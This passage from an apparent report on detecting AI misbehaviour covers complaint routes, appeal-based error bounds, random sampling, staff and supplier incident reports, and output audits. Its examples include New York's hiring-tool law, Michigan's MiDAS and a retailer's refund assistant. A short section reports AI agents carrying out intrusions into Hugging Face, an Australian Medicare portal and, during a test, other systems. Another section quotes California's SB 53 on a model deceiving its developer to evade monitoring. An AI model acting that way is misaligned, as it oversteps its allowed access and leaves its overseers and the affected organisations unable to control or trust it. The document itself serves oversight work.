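The auditors tested the complaint route by phoning 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance templates, gives a matching breakdown of the 12 calls. Three reached the department, eight went to the state's labour department and one caller was told to go back to the employer. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises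 Improvements*, also mention the caller sent back to the employer, to whom a worried applicant would probably least want to complain. They add that most of the test calls did not appear in the system as complaints about hiring tools, and that the online instructions did not explicitly explain how to file one.

Bad routing explains only a small part of why there were so few complaints. If one complaint in four gets through, the two received imply about eight attempts in two years. The one-in-four figure comes from only twelve calls, and the true share could be as low as 5%, but even that implies only about 40 attempts in a city of more than eight million people. These estimates are rough because people could also complain online. Still, if many applicants had grounds to complain, nearly all of them must have given up before calling.

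The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies with published bias audits. The department had found these companies through publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and had identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors identified at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors who did them, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. If all 17 are real and include the one that the department found, its review caught about 6% of them. The auditors attributed the difference largely to staff not using the department's own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulting the city's technology office.

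These 17 findings concern rules on testing and disclosure, and a company can break those rules while using a tool that treats everyone fairly. The sample also left out companies that had published nothing, which may be most of them. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public bias audit they knew of in early November 2024, and the 44 reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some of the others may not have had to publish one, because the city's rules apply only if an employer relies exclusively on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. But *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which only 5% of the employers covered by the law had posted a report. Applicants who want to check a tool will therefore seldom find an audit of it.

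The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints. An agency that learns of violations mainly through complaints would see little evidence of them even if they were common, which considerably weakens the department's reply.

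Enforcement may be changing. A May 2026 city council bill would create an AI office with its own online complaint portal and require it to do public outreach. The law firm WilmerHale tells clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

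Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. The software applied rules that people had programmed and did not learn from data. It is still a useful comparison because it made damaging decisions about many people, often without a human check.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The people accused faced penalties, and some had their wages garnished or lost tax refunds. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the cases and concluded that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

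*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports on a later, fuller review of 62,784 fraud findings from the same period that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself and 44% of the 22,589 that it had started and then referred to an investigator. The error rate was much lower when an investigator was involved, though those cases may have differed from the start, and 44% is still very high. Altogether, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong. WKAR (2017) reports that the state was refunding $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before.

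According to the state, most of the reversed fraud findings involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. This may help to explain why so few objected. A claimant who knew she had been overpaid may have accepted the whole letter without realising that she could contest the fraud accusation separately.

Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the 67,739 cases from the period, about 7%. Many other claimants had no chance to appeal in time. Michigan Public (2016) reports that the state's Auditor General found the agency had never notified many of the people it accused. The Auditor General also found that only 8% of the appealed fraud findings were upheld.

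Those few appeals produced some of the earliest evidence. By the spring of 2014, about half a year after the start of the period, claimants were presenting records to administrative law judges. Government Technology reports that the judges' decisions and internal agency documents suggest that some data had been lost or corrupted in the transfer from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe to MiDAS. The agency would neither confirm nor deny this. But a judge can correct only one finding at a time, and the automated findings continued for more than a year.

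People outside the agency showed that the individual cases were part of a general problem. Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who later became the agency's director, with exposing the flaws. Advocates can compare many clients' files, which no single claimant can do. The Auditor General published critical reports in early 2016. After the first state review, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) quoted Congressman Sander Levin calling for a review of every automated finding. The state finished this full review in August 2017, nearly four years after the first finding.

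### What appeals reveal about decisions nobody appealed

An appeal carries more information than a complaint, because someone examines the decision and rules on it. Suppose that people appeal a share *a* of decisions and that a share *r* of those appeals succeed. If the rulings are correct, then *a* × *r* of all decisions were wrong and came to light. Nobody has examined the remaining 1 − *a*, and anything from none to all of them may be wrong. This gives a lower and an upper bound:

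a × r ≤ share of wrong decisions ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. For some treatments, a doctor must ask the insurer for approval in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million of these requests in full or in part that year. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

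The lower bound is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3%, which is about 380,000 wrong denials. The upper bound is 9.3% + 88.5%, or 97.8%, which is about 4 million. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but these figures cover all denials, including those made without AI.

| Decisions | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
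| Denials by one insurer, Kaiser, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Traditional Medicare denials, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |
| MiDAS fraud findings, 2013 to 2015 | 7.3% | 92% | 6.7% | 99.4% |

Unappealed decisions account for nearly all of the gap between the bounds. Kaiser's lower bound is less than a tenth of the figure for all insurers, but this doesn't show that its denials are ten times as accurate, because its members appealed far fewer of them. Kaiser also runs its own hospitals, which is unusual for an insurer, so its doctors may have less reason to challenge its decisions.

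The lower bound can also be too high. KFF points out that a successful appeal may only mean that the original request lacked documents. In that case, the insurer's first answer was reasonable given the information it had, even though the patient needed the treatment.

Michigan later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed, and the results show how misleading the lower bound can be as an estimate. If 92% of the 4,955 appeals succeeded, about 4,600 findings were overturned on appeal, in addition to the 44,000 that the state reversed on review. The true share of wrong findings would then be about 72%, more than ten times the lower bound of 6.7%, so a manager would have been badly wrong to assume that innocent people would have appealed.

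The range narrows if we also assume that unappealed decisions are wrong no more often than appealed ones. The upper bound then falls to *r*, which is 80.7% for Medicare Advantage. This assumption is plausible where people with strong cases are the most likely to appeal, and it held in Michigan, where the unappealed findings were wrong 70% of the time. It is much less safe where people can't see that a decision is wrong.

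Reviewing a random sample of the unappealed decisions gives a better estimate, though it takes some staff time. For example, if reviewers found that 40% of the sampled Medicare denials were wrong, the estimate for all denials would be 9.3% + 0.885 × 40%, or about 45%.

The organisation should routinely track *a* and *r* separately for each type of decision and each version of the system. It should investigate a high *r*, even if there are very few appeals, and any rise in *r* after an update. A sudden fall in *a* may only mean that a redesigned letter has made the appeal form harder to find. Appeals also don't reveal errors in people's favour, since nobody appeals against a loan or refund they should not have received.

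### Looking for harm that nobody reports

The simplest substitute is to tell people that an AI system was involved. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify employees when they use AI for certain employment decisions (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). But New York City received two complaints in two years while its law required notices, so a notice evidently doesn't achieve much by itself, though some employers may never have sent one. A notice is more likely to work if it arrives with the decision, lists the facts the system used and gives the address of the office that handles objections. A good notice will also raise the number of complaints even when nothing new has gone wrong, so the organisation has to work out its baseline again.

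#### Contacting a random sample

An organisation can ask people about their experience instead of waiting for them to come forward. Suppose the retailer contacts 100 of the 2,000 customers who discussed refunds with the assistant this month, and 30 reply. The assistant misinformed one in five of the 2,000, so about six of the 30 got the wrong terms. If only 20% of misinformed customers notice the error, a question about satisfaction will identify about one of the six. Asking "How many days did the assistant say you had to return the item?" could identify all six, if they remember. The survey should ask for facts that staff can check against the policy, and should go out within a few days of the conversation.

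People who fear the organisation may not answer its survey either. In hiring or benefits, an independent body could run the survey and withhold respondents' names from the organisation. The survey should also be sent through a different channel from the one used for the original decision. If Michigan had sent a survey through the same channel as its fraud notices, the claimants who never received a notice would probably have missed the survey too.

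#### Test cases with known answers

Test cases don't depend on anyone noticing harm. If the assistant gets one in five refund questions wrong, and the retailer's staff ask it ten a day in the words customers use, they have an 89% chance of catching the fault on the first day. The complaint alarm in the earlier example took 1.8 months on average.

There may be no single right score for a résumé, but two résumés that differ only in the name should get the same score. Researchers have long sent such matched pairs to employers to measure discrimination. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes how the method is now applied to software, and cites a 2024 experiment in which changing only the name in a prompt shifted a language model's hiring decisions. The test is easy to repeat after every update, but it covers only the differences the tester thought of. A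 tool that ignores names may still score résumés differently because of a women's college or a gap in employment.

The complaint route needs its own test cases. The New York auditors found in just a dozen calls that most complaints were misrouted. The retailer could submit a few invented complaints each quarter, by phone, by email and at the returns desk, and count how many reach the right team under the right topic. This would replace one of the guesses in the complaint-count formula with a measurement. Staff should remove the invented complaints from the count afterwards.

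#### Comparing outcomes across groups

Bias that no individual applicant can see may be obvious when the results for all applicants are added up. The bias audits under New York's law use an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.7. By a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but it isn't proof, because the groups may have differed in their qualifications and data is missing for the many applicants who don't state their race or sex.

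*Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study which found that 96% of published audits reported passing ratios. Only 5% of covered employers published anything, so the high pass rate may reflect which employers chose to publish. An organisation that wants to know about its own tool should calculate the ratios whether or not it plans to disclose them.

The deployer should also compare outcomes over the whole process. *Applied and Filtered* mainly reports an independent audit of the partly automated hiring system at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, based on five years of decisions. The audit covers both the automated component and the wider recruitment process, because disparities can arise at several stages. For instance, a tool could rank men and women equally well while the staff who read its list favour one group. The auditors also report that the vendor and the deployer had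 different information, so a deployer may need a contractual right to the vendor's data to make this comparison.

The groups do not have to be demographic. The retailer can compare customers who asked the assistant about refunds before and after the update, and count how many the returns desk turned away. Suppose the desk normally refuses 60 of these customers a month, and the 80 customers who notice the error all do so because the desk refuses their return. Refusals then rise to 140, more than ten standard deviations above normal, while complaints under the right topic rise by only four. To see the rise in refusals, the retailer has to link conversations to purchases and wait a few weeks for the returns.

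## Incident reports from staff, suppliers and outsiders

The employee at the returns desk who turns a customer away may be the first person at the retailer to see what the assistant wrote. If she sends the system's owner an incident report with a screenshot that afternoon, the owner learns of the error without waiting for a monthly count of refusals. But she has to recognise the error as something to report, and hospital staff often fail to do this even though hospitals have had incident reporting systems for many years.

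### What to record

The engineer who receives a report has to find the conversation, reproduce the error and work out how far it has spread. A useful report on the refund fault might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Support assistant on the website, release 14 | Comparison with release 13 |
| Input | Customer asked whether boots bought five weeks ago could still go back | Reproducing the error |
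| Output | Assistant gave the limit as 60 days (screenshot attached) | Searching other conversations for the same wording |
| Intended behaviour | 30 days, under the written refund policy | Telling a fault from an unpopular rule |
| Effect | Wasted trip, return refused | Deciding how urgent the case is |
| Who noticed, and how | Returns desk, from the customer's phone | Learning which routes work |
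| Times | Conversation 3 May, noticed 11 May, reported 11 May, start of fault unknown | Calculating the detection lag |

The dates in an incident report are easy to confuse. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several report templates and notes that the European Commission's has separate fields for an incident's start, end and detection but doesn't define them. The end could be the day an engineer repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. One remedy the paper describes is for reporters to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. In the table, the start of the fault stays unknown until an engineer has tested earlier releases.

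In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and found forms ranging from 7 to 53 fields. Most record only the name of the model, although developers told the researchers that they also need its version, the location and the product through which the person reached it. The researchers argue that shorter forms attract more reports, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Their own form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows the optional ones only where they apply. Security researchers who tried early prototypes wanted an "unknown" option in some places, without which a reporter has to guess or give up.

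The retailer can shorten its form further by filling in the version and the time automatically from the conversation identifier. The employee then only has to describe what the customer asked, what the assistant answered and what happened next. She shouldn't have to name the cause. Under the Commission's template, the initial report gives a likely cause and the final report gives the definitive one.

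Reports about agents need more information, because an agent may have taken dozens of steps before anyone saw the result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools as material that can help investigators find the cause. It recommends that developers and deployers keep such records and hand them over on request. The retention period has to be longer than the usual delay before a report. If the retailer deleted its logs after 30 days, it could not use them to investigate a problem that a customer reported in the sixth week.

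### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) distinguishes it from actual harm and from the hazard behind it. At the retailer, the garbled refund terms are the hazard. If the assistant quotes 60 days and the customer happens to return the goods within 30, that is a near miss. If the customer returns them after 30 days and the desk refuses the refund, that is harm.

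The same fault can produce a near miss or actual harm, so a near-miss report is just as useful to the engineer, and it can arrive before anyone has lost money. It may also be easier to write, since no customer has been injured and there is less reason to look for someone to blame. According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does so for AI.

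An organisation can fail to record near misses if it copies a legal definition of an incident into its reporting form. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. The definition suits a duty to notify the authorities, but it would exclude nearly everything the retailer's staff could report about the assistant.

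Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Within an organisation, the simplest answer is to keep one record for each fault and attach every reported case to it. Management can then see that the retailer has one refund fault, which staff have reported nine times.

### Half of harm events missed in American hospitals

An organisation can't tell from its own reports how many incidents its staff failed to report. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) avoided this problem by finding the harm independently, then asking hospitals what they knew about it.

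*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (HHS OIG, July 2025) draws on a sample of 770 Medicare patients discharged from hospitals in October 2018. A review of medical records had identified 299 events in which care harmed these patients. Investigators then surveyed the hospitals about each event and received answers on 266, according to a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025). The hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 in an incident reporting system or another surveillance system and had missed 49%. The remaining 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

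The office had done a similar study a decade earlier, reported in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (Levinson, 2012).

| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Events on which hospitals answered | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as capture | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting and other surveillance systems |
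| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 captured events | 17 of 48 captured events with enough information |
| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The fall from 86% to 49% probably overstates the improvement in staff reporting. The later study counted more kinds of system, and if hospitals had missed all the unclear events, the share missed would be 65%. Fierce Healthcare reports that record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring 40%. At most 46% of the captured events, or about 16% of all events, were found without a record review. That is close to the 14% captured in the earlier study, so record searches may account for much of the improvement. However, hospitals answered the later survey in 2023, five years after the events, and may have lost track of some they once knew about.

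The most common reason for missing an event, accounting for 46% of missed events, was that staff didn't think of it as harm and described it as a known complication or side effect. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the other reasons: staff could not distinguish 20% of missed events from the patient's illness, did not normally report 16% (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%), and learned of 4% too late because they occurred after discharge. Hospitals identified only 8% as events their systems should have caught.

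Hospitals were no more likely to capture serious events than those that caused temporary harm, and in the 2012 study staff had reported only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

Hospitals also did little about the events they captured. If the 48 events with enough information are typical, hospitals investigated about one in eight of all the harm events and changed something after about one in twelve. When they did not investigate, they gave reasons similar to those for not capturing events, such as that the complication was a known risk. Maxwell found hospitals similarly lenient about reporting to outside bodies. Rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported five.

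### What carries over to AI systems

The method carries over best. The retailer could have someone who doesn't run the assistant check 100 random refund conversations against the policy. About 20 would contain the wrong terms, and the reviewer could then look for staff reports on those 20. If there were none, the retailer would know that it can infer very little from a lack of staff reports. A conversation log is in one respect easier to review than a medical record, because the reviewer can use the policy to determine whether an answer was right. But the log won't show what happened to the customer afterwards.

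Staff who work with AI probably also learn to treat harm as normal. Hospital staff excused harm as a known complication, and staff who use an AI assistant can just as easily say that such systems make things up now and then. In the 2012 study, hospital administrators wanted reports of every kind of harm, but none of the hospitals whose administrators were interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report. For AI, half a page of examples would help: an answer that contradicts a written policy, a promise the company can't keep, another customer's details in a reply, or an action nobody asked for. The list should end by inviting staff to report anything else that looks wrong. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) notes that some hospitals tracked only serious injuries, deaths or events on an official list, and so missed the rest.

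The 49% figure doesn't apply to AI systems, because an AI fault keeps producing new cases and a single good report may reveal it. The retailer's staff could miss 99% of the wrong answers and still find the fault, whereas a hospital that misses one patient's infection has missed that event for good.

Repetition makes a report more likely only if different people judge the cases differently. In the 2012 study, staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, a common source of infection. Hospitals had trained staff to treat falls as reportable, while catheter infections were routine. If everyone at the returns desk considers a muddled answer about refunds routine, nobody will report it, however often it happens.

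Nurses also had better opportunities to notice problems, since no employee is with the customer when the assistant answers. Nurses wrote 31 of the 40 reports in 2012, mostly after observing patients during routine care.

### Blame and replies

People who report a problem have to believe that the report won't hurt them and that someone will use it. Lean Blog, following the management researcher Ethan Burris, calls the opposite beliefs fear and futility, and argues that the hospital findings fit futility better. The blog's author sells a book on the subject, and the hospital investigators did not set out to measure either belief. But if only 11 of 48 captured events led to a change, staff could reasonably conclude that reporting is a waste of time.

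Wei and Heim describe the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports about American civil aviation and is designed to reduce the fear of reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, so it handed the system to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA can guarantee reporters' anonymity and offer some protection from liability. In the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied, reporting systems were rarely used both to learn from incidents and to punish people for them, because people are reluctant to report to an organisation that might fine them.

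A retailer has no outside body like NASA to collect its incident reports, but it can keep them out of performance reviews and send them to someone other than the reporter's manager or the team that built the assistant. It should also not pay that team bonuses for low report numbers. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators in the 2012 study said their data were sometimes hard to interpret, for instance because a rise in reports could mean either more harm or better reporting. If a manager treats every rise as bad news, staff will soon report less, even if the assistant's behaviour has not improved.

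Anonymous reports are harder to investigate because an engineer can't ask the reporter for a missing screenshot. Only three of the 12 systems in the survey by Longpre and colleagues allow them. For most staff reports, a sensible arrangement is confidentiality, where the receiving team knows the reporter's name but doesn't pass it on. People who don't trust even that team should have an anonymous form.

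Anyone who reports an incident should get an acknowledgement within a day and a short account of the findings once someone has looked into it. They should get this account even when the assistant was right, because it shows them what counts as misbehaviour. The evidence on how much replies increase reporting is mostly opinion, but each reply takes only a few minutes.

### How quickly staff would report the refund fault

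Suppose the retailer's staff see 5% of the 400 faulty conversations each month, or 20, because a customer shows them the chat or the assistant hands the conversation over. If they recognise the error in 30% of these and report half of the errors they recognise, the system's owner receives 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3 reports a month.

If these reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the first arrives after 10 days on average, when the assistant has misinformed about 130 customers, and the third after a month, when it has misinformed about 400. The chance that no report arrives in the first month is 5%. One such report should be enough to act on, as with a complaint that quotes the assistant contradicting a written policy, because waiting for a third to confirm a pattern triples the average delay.

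The three shares are assumptions, but they show where effort pays:

| Change | Reports a month | Mean wait for the first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 days |
| Staff recognise 60% of errors instead of 30% | 6 | 5 days |
| Staff report one in ten instead of half | 0.6 | 50 days |
| Form accepts only cases of actual harm | 1 | 1 month |

The second row shows roughly what a good list of examples might achieve. The third row could result if early reporters never hear back. The last row assumes that the returns desk honours the wrong terms in two out of three recognised cases to avoid an argument. Those customers lose nothing, so their cases count only as near misses.

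All these waits end when the report arrives. If a report then sits in a shared inbox for two weeks, the detection lag in the first row more than doubles.

### News from outside

Outsiders can discover misbehaviour that an organisation's staff never see, particularly when an agent acts on somebody else's systems. Three such cases became public in 2026.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure and nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

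In another case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after learning of it. A company that measures only its own detection lag would leave out the delay in telling the portal's owner, who may have needed the news more urgently than OpenAI did.

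In the third case, Google confirmed after a press report that a Gemini model had carried out intrusions during a test in May. The public could then be sure of what had happened, but the confirmation does not show when Google's managers first knew.

These cases can't show how often outsiders are the first to notice a problem, because a developer that spots an intrusion early and settles it privately with the victim may never appear in the news. They do illustrate how a victim can see that something entered its systems but may not know whose agent it was, while the developer has the agent's logs but may not know that there is a victim. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. An organisation that runs agents should therefore log their connections to outside systems,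 so that it can check within hours whether one of its agents was involved in an incident that someone else has reported.

Outsiders also have to know where to report problems. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted were unaware of the channels that exist, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, and researchers end up posting some of their findings on social media. Wei and Heim add that not every developer has a channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always record what the harm was.

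For the retailer, one address listed on its website and in the assistant's chat window would be enough, if someone reads the messages every day. The form should ask whether the reporter has told anyone else or plans to publish. People who handle such reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, but only two of the 12 forms ask for it.

### Notices from suppliers

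The retailer probably buys its model from a provider, perhaps through a software company that built the assistant. Either supplier may find a fault before the retailer does, since it sees how the same model behaves for many customers. A provider that receives one puzzling report from each of 20 retailers can see a pattern that no single retailer could. This is also a reason for the retailer to pass on single reports instead of waiting until it is certain.

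Deployers can't assume that they will hear about flaws reported to others. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws don't normally share them with others who may be affected, and saw little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors. Public logs help, but they can be late. For example, Anthropic reported two bugs in its incident log on 9 September 2025, after it had fixed them.

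The contract is therefore the place to settle what a supplier must say. A useful fault notice gives:

- the affected models and versions, and the dates and times
- the symptoms, with an example
- the approximate share of requests affected
- a way for the deployer to identify its own affected conversations
- the name of someone who can answer questions

The retailer most needs the dates and the means of identification, because they let it find the customers who got a wrong answer. If it is told only that "some users may have experienced degraded quality", it has to search all 40,000 of the month's conversations. If there is an intermediary, the contract should also set a deadline for forwarding notices. If two companies each take a week to pass on the news, the lag grows by two weeks and about 190 more customers are misinformed.

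Notices of planned changes can be even more useful than notices of faults, because a provider always knows when it is about to update a model but can report a fault only after finding it. If the retailer hears about an update the day before, it can run its refund test cases on the new version the next morning and probably catch the fault that day, instead of waiting an average of ten days for the first staff report.

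### Legal protection and California's SB 53

Some reports are accusations against the organisation itself. An employee who believes that managers are ignoring a dangerous fault may have to report it to someone more senior or outside the company. A promise of fair treatment from those managers is of little use, so legal protection matters more here than the design of the reporting form.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was one of the first laws on incident reporting by AI developers. It requires companies that develop the most capable models, known as frontier models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within legal deadlines. Wei and Heim note that it also created a hotline for the public. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries after a loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer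 to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided that the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for disclosing, in good faith, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously through an internal channel. The company must update the reporter monthly on the investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

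These rules address the fear of punishment, the suspicion that nobody will act, and the risk that a manager will bury the report. But they are narrow. A misstated refund policy is not a catastrophic risk, and the retailer doesn't develop frontier models, so its staff would have to rely on general employment and whistleblower law. The retailer could still copy the arrangement, since sending updates to people who report problems and a quarterly list to the board would take little effort.

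People outside the company have weaker protection. A researcher who probes a system for flaws may face legal liability even if her intentions are good. Longpre and colleagues call for "safe harbor" rules to protect this work. A company can reduce the risk itself by publishing a promise not to sue people who test its systems within stated limits and report what they find.

### What public incident databases can show

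Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents from around the world. They include the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A retailer planning its tests can look up what other companies' assistants got wrong, and a manager who is told that a failure is theoretical can point to a documented case.

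The databases can't show how common a failure is, because so few incidents get into them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out the filters an incident has to pass. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive and reach a person who reports it, and the database must then pick up the report and consider it within scope. A shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media has a good chance of passing them all. The retailer's fault, which causes 400 small, scattered losses a month, would probably fail at the second.

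The selection also favours certain companies and kinds of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, cautions that the databases contain too many entries about large, English-speaking companies because they rely on the media. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, cautions that harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, are under-reported because they rarely produce a single event to report. All of its accounts came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from a child.

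Trends are no more reliable than totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database: public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. If entries double in a year, the cause could be more failures, more reporting or both. Incidents are also hard to count by type, because the database hosts several classification schemes and, according to Sidhu and colleagues, its editors have not applied any of them to every entry.

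The databases are also slow. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) reports that an incident can take days, weeks or months to appear in them. That delay starts only once somebody has made the incident public. The tribunal's decision on Air Canada's chatbot came 15 months after the chatbot had misinformed Jake Moffatt. A company that relied on a database to find its own faults would learn of most of them very late or not at all. But it can use entries about other companies straight away, by turning each relevant one into a test question for its own system.

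## What an audit can find and when

Complaints and incident reports depend on somebody noticing a problem. An auditor can pick 300 of the retailer's conversations and read them even if no customer or employee has mentioned refunds. Whether she finds the refund fault depends mainly on what she tests and how many cases she reads. Management hears of it sooner if she audits more often and reports more quickly.

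### What auditors test

A control is anything an organisation does to prevent or catch errors. Suppose the retailer requires staff to ask the assistant 30 refund questions after every update. An auditor can check whether this rule is written down, whether staff follow it, or whether the assistant's answers are right.

| What the auditor tests | Question at the retailer | Evidence | Could it reveal the refund fault? |
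|---|---|---|---|
| The control exists (test of design) | Does a written rule require refund questions after each update? | The procedure | No |
| The control operates (test of operating effectiveness) | Did someone ask the questions after release 14? | Dated test results | Only if the results show wrong answers that nobody acted on |
| The outputs are right (substantive test) | Does the assistant give customers the 30-day limit? | Conversations, compared with the refund policy | Yes |

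The retailer could pass both tests of the control while the fault continues. If the update garbled the terms for sale items but all 30 questions concern full-price goods, staff can ask every question and file every result while customers still get wrong answers. An auditor who read the logs of Wu's 67 empty checks, which always reported a pass, would probably have concluded that those controls were operating. Finding misbehaviour directly requires comparing the system's outputs with its intended behaviour.

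Internal auditors usually test whether controls exist and operate, so they can audit an AI system the way they audit payroll, without judging the system's answers. Outside assurance, in which an independent firm gives an opinion for customers, investors or a regulator, also usually covers controls or compliance with a written standard. The bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools are an exception, because the auditor calculates selection rates from the tools' results.

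Public audit offices, which check government bodies on behalf of a parliament, also concentrate on controls. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office on discrimination in official decisions, explicitly excludes individual cases and the question of whether discrimination occurs. Auditors focus on controls out of professional habit, not because rules require it, so a manager who receives a clean audit report should ask whether anyone examined the system's outputs.

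### The steps of an audit that tests outputs

1. **List the systems.** Auditors can't choose a system they have never heard of, so the inventory has to include AI features inside purchased software. Each entry needs an owner, a version and the decisions that the system affects. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported on one such count by the Dutch audit office, which found 70 government departments and agencies using AI. Most of their systems were in the "minimal risk" class, but the office warned that these could still endanger privacy.
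2. **Choose by risk.** The auditors should start with systems that can do the most damage or affect the most people. The retailer would pick its support assistant before a tool that drafts product descriptions.
3. **Write down what correct behaviour is.** The auditors and the system's owner should agree on this before anyone sees the results. For the retailer, a correct answer gives the 30-day limit and promises no exceptions.
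4. **Draw the cases.** A random sample gives an estimate of how common errors are. A targeted sample, for instance of conversations about sale items, finds an error faster where someone already suspects one, but its error rate doesn't apply to the other conversations. The team that runs the assistant should draw neither.
5. **Grade them independently.** The graders work from the written criteria and don't know which release produced an answer. A second person checks every answer that a grader marks as wrong.
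6. **Write the finding.** It gives the criterion, what the assistant did instead, how often, the effect on customers and the cause if anyone knows it.
7. **Get a response from management.** Managers accept or dispute the finding in writing. If they accept it, they name a person and a date for the repair.
8. **Follow up.** The auditors grade fresh conversations after the repair. A note from the engineers that they have fixed the fault is not enough.

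Checking that a repair worked can take more work than finding the fault. Fourteen refund conversations were enough to find the fault, because one in five contained it. But 14 correct answers after the repair would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate in refund conversations was below about 19%. To show that it was below 1%, the auditors would have to read 299 refund conversations and find no errors.

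### How many cases to read

If a share *p* of all conversations contains the fault, a conversation drawn at random is free of it with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* conversations in a sample are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one faulty case sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for *n*:

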